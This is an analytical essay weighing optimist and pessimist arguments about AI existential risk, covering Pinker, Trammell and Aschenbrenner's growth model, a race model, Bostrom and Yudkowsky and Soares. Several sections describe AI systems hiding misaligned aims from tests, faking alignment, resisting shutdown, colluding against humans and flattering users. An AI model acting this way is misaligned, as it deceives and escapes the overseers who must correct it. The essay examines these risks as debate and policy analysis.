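In *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (The Economic Times, 2025), the Indian economics columnist Swaminathan Aiyar cites Simon's bet as an example of ingenuity and markets defeating a prediction of doom, and he expects ingenuity to keep AI in check too. He also mentions earlier fears about nuclear winter and genetic engineering that did not come true. He grants that AI brings new problems, including disinformation and misuse.

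The extra examples don't help him much. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and it remains untested because there hasn't been one. Genetic engineering did turn out far safer than many people feared, but the human ingenuity involved took the form of a pause followed by regulation. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions. In 1976 the US government issued rules for the laboratories it funded.

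Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. The essay calls both men fatalists and argues that people can innovate their way out of scarcity. It makes better points about AI. Yudkowsky often compares fighting a superintelligence to a child playing against a chess computer, but the essay responds that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, while the real world is much harder to simulate. It adds that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns. One reader replied that returns probably do diminish at some point, but that it matters whether this happens before or after AI becomes dangerous.

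The essay also points to the harm of acting on a false alarm, which for AI would include the deaths of people waiting for drugs that AI could have helped discover. It asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. That is fair, though one could equally ask the optimists what event, short of a catastrophe, would change their minds.

James Pethokoukis, an American economics writer, drew the same comparison when Ehrlich died in March 2026. Ehrlich had appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times between 1968 and 1981. In *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published in his newsletter Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis asks readers to imagine Yudkowsky on a similar programme once or twice a year for a decade, with 10 or 15 million people watching. He worries about how far an alarm can spread, which is separate from whether it is true.

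All three writers base their case on repeated predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, none of which came true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the predicted disasters, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs judging separately. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made that point in 2024 in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*, a reply to people who dismissed AI risk because earlier generations had wrongly feared coffee. He argued that a past false alarm tells you very little about a new case, because it shows only that people can be wrong about dangers, which nobody doubts. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, added that people who argue by analogy "at least need to use close analogies".

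A list of past extinction predictions is also flawed because nobody would be alive to add a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and their record is mixed. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen, for example, were right that the cod were in decline. Past failures are a decent reason to distrust a forecaster who offers a date and little else, but judging AI risk requires examining the mechanisms that would reduce it.

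### Pinker's version

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, gives reasons specific to AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress, he argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish for power. Evolution gave humans both, but an engineer can build a system that solves problems without seeking power. He also found it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but foolish enough to misread an order, since understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. And he expected developers to build AI gradually, test it and keep adjusting it, as engineers do with everything else. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes, largely with approval, a passage in which he calls talk of an existential threat "unmoored" from the history of technology, among other subjects.

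Pinker does not think safety improves on its own. When he says engineers will make AI safe, he refers back to his chapter on accidents, where laws and liability also play a part. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to just over one in 2015. Engineers designed better brakes and seat belts, but Congress also gave the government power to set car safety standards in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had accused manufacturers of selling dangerous cars, and most states later required people to wear seat belts. Liability helped make factories safer. From 1911, American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers whoever was at fault, which in effect put a price on an externality by making dangerous machines expensive for their owners.

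He makes other concessions in the book. He borrows the economist Paul Romer's distinction between complacent optimism, like that of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism, like that of a child who wants a treehouse and realizes that somebody has to build it. He also allows that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful, tamper-proof computer, and he advises against building one. That is good advice, but it works only if every developer follows it or can be forced to.

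In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, because he thinks debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out four arguments in an open letter. In the most relevant one, he denied that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, he wrote, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If so, even a very capable AI has to proceed partly by trial and error, which gives people a chance to notice when something is going wrong.

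Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He also noted that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger language models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Later models could do those sums and much harder ones. Alexander added that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, which suggests something like general ability.

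Alexander clearly has the better argument about the forecasts. But Pinker's point about knowledge still holds, because a system can be more intelligent in every respect and still need an experiment to learn what a new drug does. How much time this gives people depends on how fast an AI can run experiments and how much it can learn from what people have already written.

Pinker (2026) responded in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which attacks *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human aims, brings enormous prosperity and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that 2027, the year its authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. The scenario places the killing in mid-2030, however, so that part cannot yet be checked. His subtitle distinguishes AI safety from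 AI doom, roughly as he did in 2018, when he argued that people have to work at making AI safe, as they do with cars, and can do so without believing that it will exterminate them.

Steven Pinker's argument about motives is weaker. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he had missed the argument that almost any aim gives a system a reason to resist being switched off.

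### Safety as part of the product

In his engineering argument, Pinker quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about AI, meant this as a standard his field should adopt. The argument also has a commercial side, because people buy AI to get things done and a system that ignores them is a bad product, like a car with weak brakes. Competition should therefore push developers to make AI do what its users intend.

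Work at OpenAI provides good evidence for this. In 2022 the company's researchers used people's ratings of answers to train versions of the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, with a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. The raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT came out of the same work later that year, so a technique for aligning AI with its users helped to create the mass market for AI.

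The incentive covers harms that customers would notice and suffer themselves. Customers can't easily tell a model that behaves well only while people are checking from one that always behaves well, so they will pay the same for either. Satisfying the buyer also doesn't protect anyone else from what the buyer does with the system.

### Tools for defenders

Most AI abilities that help an attacker also help a defender. Thieves can use a program that finds flaws in a bank's software, but the bank can run it first, on code that outsiders never see. One repair then protects every customer. Defenders also usually have more money and staff than attackers, and they can work openly.

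In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker borrowed another reason for confidence from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly argued that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and that large conspiracies are hard to assemble and easy to betray. In 2018 this plausibly explained why lone attackers had not done more damage. AI could weaken the argument by doing work that would otherwise require accomplices.

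Having the same tools does not make attack and defense equally easy. A company can sometimes repair software in a day, but making enough vaccine for a new disease takes months. Defenders against a misaligned AI might have to rely on other AI systems trained in the same way, with the same faults.

### Small failures first

If developers build AI gradually, as Pinker expects, its early failures should be modest, and fixing them should make the next version safer. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to the point of praising bad ideas. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. AI companies have also paused some training after more serious incidents.

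Pethokoukis makes a more general argument in *AI acceleration*, an earlier Faster, Please! piece. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that a society cannot act at all if it insists on knowing the outcome first. The piece argues that because perfect foresight is impossible, a society should build up wealth and know-how and use them, "assuming adequate governance", to "solve problems as they happen".

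Aviation is probably the best precedent. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators recover the flight recorders and engineers change every aircraft of that type, so each disaster makes the next one less likely. This method works when a small failure is visible and has the same cause as the big one people want to prevent. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to catch because millions of people could see it.

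### Richer societies buy more safety

The claim that wealth buys safety has the most careful defence of the four. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which a society "pivots to safety" as it grows richer, and cites as evidence the growing share of spending that goes on health. In the United States, health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to nearly 18% in 2019.

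Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out what this would mean for the risk of human extinction. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. Their model has a single decision-maker, the planner, who chooses how much of the world's potential consumption to give up for safety. *A* is the most the world could consume, which grows with technology, and *x* is the share that it does consume, so actual consumption is *A* × *x*. The rest pays for things like pandemic detection, or represents what the world forgoes when the planner bans a dangerous process. The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. In the model,

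hazard rate = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *c* is a constant, and α and β determine how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the share consumed. In the authors' simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles. If *x* halves, the hazard falls to a quarter.

The model requires β to be larger than α. If technology doubles and the planner holds consumption constant, putting all the extra output into safety, then *x* halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which cuts it in half. If α were larger than β, the hazard would rise even then, and no amount of safety spending would save a civilisation that kept consuming.

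Whether the planner wants to spend the extra output on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists model the value of an extra dollar as proportional to 1 ÷ *C*^γ, where *C* is consumption. With γ at 1.5, the paper's central estimate, someone who becomes four times as rich values an extra dollar only an eighth as much. Giving up 1% of consumption now means giving up four times as many dollars, but each matters only an eighth as much, so the sacrifice hurts half as much as before. Death is also a greater loss, because the person has a better life to lose.

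The planner keeps cutting consumption until the pain of a further cut equals the benefit of the extra safety. At that point

hazard rate = *C*^(1−γ) ÷ (β × *V*)

where *V* is the value of humanity's future. With γ above 1 there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so *V* eventually levels off. From then on, at a γ of 1.5, the planner halves the hazard each time consumption quadruples. The effect disappears if extra consumption never loses its value. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of AI services the same weight at every date, and so leaves out this reason for a richer world to want more safety.

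Risk rises at first because a poor planner values an extra dollar too much, and the future too little, to give up anything for safety, so *x* stays at 1 and the hazard grows with technology. Once the world is rich enough, the planner starts cutting *x*, and the hazard falls even though technology keeps getting more dangerous. The paper calls this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Later economists applied his curve to pollution.

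Long-term survival requires γ to be greater than 1, because the hazard has to shrink fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. With a constant hazard of even 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard settles at a positive level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for the total to be finite.

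The simulation starts in 1949, with parameters chosen so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins falling around 2050. In it, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on. Even the ideal planner accepts the other 35%, because this planner discounts the future by 2% a year and finds greater safety too expensive. The eventual decline is also slow, since the model's formula has the hazard falling by 0.4% a year in the long run, which takes about 170 years to halve it. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft asked why the graphs covered centuries if AI might arrive within decades. Another replied that faster growth would compress the timescale.

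The formula for the hazard is also a guess about its shape, which nobody has measured. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, found its conclusions "not very robust" for a similar reason. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper Harris (2023) summarises, objected that the danger comes from technology, not from consumption as the earlier version assumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since put the level of technology directly into the formula, and believe this answers his criticism.

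### What the model implies about speed

In this model faster growth is safer, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and gets rich sooner. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Pethokoukis concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". He also notes a more cautious result from the economist Chad Jones, who found that if people are risk-averse enough, even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction, unless AI also helped them live longer.

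The paper gives Pethokoukis less support than he suggests. It considers an acceleration of all technology at once, and warns that speeding up some technologies without the others could have a different effect. It also says that its result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Growth makes the world safer in its model partly because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

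The result also changes if the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides (2025) give the example of building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". If each new system carries a fixed risk, building the same systems faster leaves the total risk unchanged. If introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, building faster can increase the total. Safety policy can still make faster growth the safer choice, especially where one measure covers many experiments, as testing waste water for new diseases does. The abstract of the December 2025 version says that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage from the same version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can be finite, so growth can be too fast.

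### A planner's choice and a market's

The hazard falls in this model because one planner weighs everyone's lives against everyone's consumption, but no such planner exists. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, raised this objection to the early draft, and a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes him. He argued that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, "no matter how high consumption levels are".

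The planner's formula shows what happens if countries count only part of the harm. If a country with a tenth of the world's population cares only about its own people, it puts *V* at a tenth of its full value. At any given level of consumption, it then tolerates ten times as much hazard from its own activities as the planner would. The hazard still falls as such countries grow rich, but it starts falling later and from a higher peak.

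Competition could do more damage than that, because it rewards whoever takes the risk. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis, finds that competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, but until then may spend less on safety than a planner would. A competitor with a large lead can sometimes match the planner's level of safety and still win. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise accept the Kuznets curve for an economy "with humans still in charge", unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it.

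The growth of health spending doesn't resolve the objection, because patients mostly buy treatment for themselves and their families. A safer AI system protects everybody, including people and companies that paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that real policy is optimal. They write that if it isn't, the benefit of faster growth may shrink or even reverse. In their example, safety measures divide the hazard from technology by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years, however fast technology advances. If the hazard before safety measures grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the remaining hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is *e*^−2, or about 14%. If faster progress makes it grow as (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

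They reply that anyone who wants to slow technology down for the sake of survival has to show a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. They also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that the present response to existential risk is far from optimal even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The model does not predict how long such a failure would last. It shows that people will want more safety as they grow richer, but somebody still has to turn that wish into rules, as governments did for CFCs.

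## The case that the feedback fails for AI

Governments had thirteen years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and during that time British scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer. Some people who study AI risk expect to have neither that much time nor such measurements. They argue that people cannot learn from a mistake that causes extinction, that a capable AI system may resist attempts to correct it, and that competition will reward developers for skipping precautions. Any one of these would weaken the kind of feedback that ended shortages, and together they would leave very little of it.

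### No second attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and an existential risk is global and terminal. An existential risk would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom wrote that with such risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

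Even the famines in Ehrlich's prologue would have been endurable in this sense, since the survivors could have changed how they farmed. Bostrom listed resource depletion as an existential risk, but in a group he thought much less likely than sudden extinction. He worried that the survivors of some other catastrophe might lack the easily mined coal, oil and ore they would need to rebuild. He put a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, fourth on his list of sudden ways to go extinct, and put third the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

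*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) likewise calls for "foresight rather than trial and error". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, accepts much of the optimists' evidence. He reviews two centuries of rising incomes and lifespans and concedes that the burden of proof appears to fall on the pessimist, especially since so many earlier pessimists were wrong. But he argues that people gained the power to destroy themselves only with nuclear weapons, so most of that record comes from a time when they could not have made a fatal mistake.

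His main example is a near miss. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine, B-59. Its crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines sent to Cuba, those two officers could have fired without anyone else's consent. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also needed, and he refused. The episode became public only decades later, so most people who might have learned from it at the time did not know about it.

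The trial-and-error argument proves less than it first appears to. People can't learn from the final disaster, but they might still learn from smaller ones with the same cause, as aircraft engineers do. In an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that humanity mostly learns by trial and error. He did not think Covid-19 could plausibly end humanity, yet the article judged that people had mishandled a disease far less deadly than the flu of 1918. Past pandemics had given plenty of warning. To show that AI is worse, the pessimist needs a reason to think small failures won't come first, or that people will learn the wrong lesson from them.

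### A hazard that plans

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain how misalignment could arise by comparing training to evolution. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and so people came to like sweetness. For most of history, sweet food was also rich in energy. Then people invented sucralose, which is intensely sweet but has almost no calories. An AI system's aims could likewise diverge from what its developers want once it has new options.

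A system that understood its position would also have a reason to hide the difference while it was weak, because developers retrain systems that misbehave. Tests meant to find the fault would then miss it. Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the gap between the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Developers can test the system only before that point, but it has to behave safely afterward, when a failure would be final. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair, although a probe has no reason to hide its faults.

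They do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win, just as a beginner cannot say which moves a chess program will use to beat him. They want an international agreement that stops anyone from building such a system, because they think no correction will be possible afterwards.

The comparison with evolution is good evidence that an AI's aims will differ from the intended ones, but weaker evidence of how much they will differ. People who sweeten their coffee with sucralose still eat nourishing food, so their aims have only partly diverged from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would have far more options than people do, and that very few of its possible goals would be best achieved by leaving humans alive and in control of the land and energy they use. That may be right, but it is a judgement about minds nobody has yet built, and their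 book's title states it with more certainty than the evidence supports.

### Two developers in a race

A developer who accepted all this might still continue, for fear that a less careful rival would build powerful AI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this situation. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

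Each developer values a safe AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A developer doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7, its follower has 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. Both know these numbers, and the leader wins a tie.

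| Stage | Leader's precautions | Follower's precautions | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 1.00 | 1.00 | Leader | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Follower cuts | 1.00 | 0.75 | Follower | 25% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Leader responds | 0.90 | 0.75 | Leader | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Neither gains by changing | 0.40 | 0.20 | Leader | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

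Once the follower cuts its precautions, the leader will lose if it keeps its own in full. Losing that way is worth 0.38 to the leader, while trimming slightly and winning is worth 0.90, so it trims. The follower then cuts again, and the two keep cutting until the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity (*e*), here 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. To overtake the leader at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.2, and winning with so few precautions is worth less to it than letting the leader win. Both are now worse off than if neither had cut anything, and these values don't count the effects on anyone else. With *e* at 1 the chance of disaster would be 80%, while at 0.2 or lower neither would cut at all.

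In the model, more information can also make disaster more likely. For two developers at the highest enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, but 67% if each knows both. With five developers, the figures are 80% and 83%. A price signal rewards people for relieving a shortage, but learning that a rival is close encourages a developer to take more risk.

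Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a strict trade-off between speed and safety. In practice, competition does not always undermine safety. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it both better behaved and easier to sell, and companies have sometimes paused training even with competitors close behind. The trade-off is most severe for precautions that customers cannot see. The model also suggests remedies, since developers who merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims have less reason to race.

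### When destruction gets cheap

The danger could come from a single invention, even without a race between a few large developers. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

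He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have tried to close physics departments or confiscate glass, but eventually someone would have worked out the method, and among millions of people a few would have used it. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Physicists did not know that when they began, so he attributes the escape to luck.

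Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

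This reverses Simon's problem, because the danger is that destruction becomes cheap, and a low price draws in more users. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb. Civilisation could probably survive if that were possible, but probably not if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise would enable more teams to make such a pathogen.

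Careful people can also draw a black ball by miscalculating. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom supposes that they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and that ruling this out would have taken ten more years. They might still have tested the bomb because they feared that Hitler would not wait that long to test his own.

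He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Past inventions offer limited reassurance. If a thousand of them had included no black ball, the chance for each would probably be below about 0.3%, but at 0.3%, another thousand would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. He thinks a general defence against such inventions would require worldwide real-time surveillance, and that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

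### Four ways to survive

AI would destroy humanity before anyone corrects it only if four conditions hold. AI systems must become able to overpower any human response. People must fail to halt AI development before then, which is more likely if warning signs come late, are mistaken for ordinary faults or never come. Some of the systems must have aims that conflict with human survival, or serve people who have such aims. And people must fail to detect and disable those systems in time.

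In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask anyone who dismisses the risk to explain which of these premises fails. They count near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice as destruction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years.

In the story they call technical plateau, the science proves too hard. They doubt this will happen, because AI can help to improve AI and systems have improved predictably with more computing power. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. They grant that language models may lack the ability to plan, or may run out of human text to learn from, but those obstacles may last only decades.

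A cultural plateau, meaning a lasting ban on dangerous AI, requires governments to agree that the danger is real, give up the profits and trust one another to comply. A frightening accident could bring them together, as the *Hindenburg* fire helped end airship travel. But the most likely accidents are small and would persuade few people. An accident would also have to be clearly AI's fault and have no easy engineering fix. Even many deaths may not lead to a ban, since cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

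Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

Survival through alignment requires only that an AI have no reason to destroy people, even if it doesn't love them. But an AI that cared only about mathematics would still need energy and materials, so it would compete with people for scarce resources, and it might resist their attempts to control it. If an indifferent AI left for space, its developers would go back to work on one that stayed.

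Oversight means finding and disabling dangerous systems, whatever their goals. Every check depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. A 90% chance of surviving for 3,000 years requires an average risk of no more than about one in 28,000 a year. That standard is severe partly because the period is so long. One reply, based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, is that the total risk stays limited if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. But Cappelen and his co-authors expect new AI abilities to keep arriving before the means to control them, so the risk would jump from time to time even if it was falling overall.

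Their estimate of the total danger multiplies the chances that each of the four layers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, humanity's chance of destruction is about 6%. At 90% it is one in 10,000, and at 10% it is about 66%. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. But these results differ by a factor of more than 6,000 and none of the inputs is a measurement, so the method is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. Assuming 50% for each layer isn't neutral either, because dividing the same hopes into eight layers and giving each 50% would lower the total to 0.4%.

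### Objections and replies

Intelligence may achieve less than the pessimists assume because, as Pinker points out, it needs experiments. An essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, goes further and denies both that people are powerful enough to make a weapon that could kill everyone and that they are too weak to recover from their errors.

The essay's optimism about weapons is hard to reconcile with an accident that Bostrom described in 2002. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, and the deaths occurred in a laboratory, so this falls well short of a threat to everyone. But making it did not require superhuman intelligence. The limits on intelligence are a better answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires an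 AI that can defeat all of humanity, than to people worried about misuse, whose argument requires only one that can help a small team.

Having many AI systems might also prevent any one from taking over. If their goals differed, each would have a reason to expose the others, and people could use some to watch the rest. Yudkowsky has long answered that very capable systems could strike bargains among themselves that left humans out. History gives his argument some support, since centuries of rivalry among the European powers did little to protect the peoples they colonised. Cappelen and his co-authors add that a balance among misaligned systems would have to survive every new ability that any of them acquired. The systems' developers also compete, and in the race model more competitors usually means more danger. Still, systems roughly as capable as people would find it much harder to bargain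 in secret, so having many of them could give people more time.

The most serious objection is that gradual deployment would produce the small failures that the pessimists say will be missing. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, the first to resist correction should do so badly. People would catch it and learn what to look for, and the serious incidents of 2026 were discovered while people could still respond. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect developers to train away the behaviour they caught, which could leave the underlying aim in place and make a later system better at hiding it. Gradual progress therefore helps if developers can tell whether a system has changed its aims or has learned to hide them.

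## The case for building defences before they are needed

Some writers think societies can adapt to dangerous AI, but only if they start before the danger arrives. They do not expect markets to start that early on their own. The seed that eased India's food crisis came from breeders whom foundations and governments had funded for two decades, and these writers want similar funding for defences against dangerous AI.

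In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would run short of bread within decades, because farmers relied on nitrate fertiliser from Chile and the deposits would not last. He thought chemists could prevent the shortage by learning to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber managed it in a laboratory in 1909, and the German company BASF opened a factory in 1913. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, holds up Crookes as a model in *Why I'm a Proud Solutionist* (2021). Crawford thinks people can take a problem seriously and still expect to solve it, and that safety is a part of progress they achieve by deliberately working on it.

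Crookes's problem was easier in one way, since BASF could sell the fertiliser. Many defences against AI have no obvious customer.

### Adaptation in three steps

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce the harm from AI. Developers and governments can change the systems, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who may use them. The other way is adaptation, which takes the systems and their spread as given and changes the rest of society so that they do less damage. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

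Bernardi and his co-authors want both controls on AI developers and defences against harm, but expect the controls to get harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A government that relied on controlling developers would have to watch more of them every year, including smaller ones.

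They propose a three-step cycle. A society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses responses to it, then carries them out and measures whether they work. The measurements show what risk remains, and the cycle starts again. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Researchers first work out how the attack would happen and look for early signs that AI could help with it. Records of large training runs can show where new abilities are likely to appear, and tests before release can show whether a system finds flaws in software. Reports of real incidents come last, after some harm has happened. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on this kind of forecast when they funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software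 flaws had spread.

In the second step, the government looks for places to interrupt the attack. Avoidance makes an attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The grid's operators could themselves use AI to find and repair the flaws. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals can keep backup generators, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

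The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that terrorists attack the grid ten times a year, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs $500 million. The expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $1 billion a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to an eighth, or $125 million. But if AI later allows eight times as many attempts, the loss returns to $1 billion and society has to adapt again.

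Bernardi and his co-authors expect trouble at the third step. The people who understand a risk may fail to convince anyone else, the responsible institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may not coordinate. Serious measures against smoking came decades after the discovery that it kills.

They also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to do better than people. Avoidance means restricting automation in high-stakes jobs, and defence means requiring a person to approve certain decisions. The remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from power, much as competition authorities break up companies. This depends on the agencies still being able to remove them, so it is much less useful against a system that has planned for an attempt to remove it than against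 a bad automated manager.

### The adaptation buffer

How much a society can do to prepare for a dangerous AI capability depends on how long it has between learning of the capability and facing people who misuse it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any system has it, and ends when the capability is widely and cheaply available.

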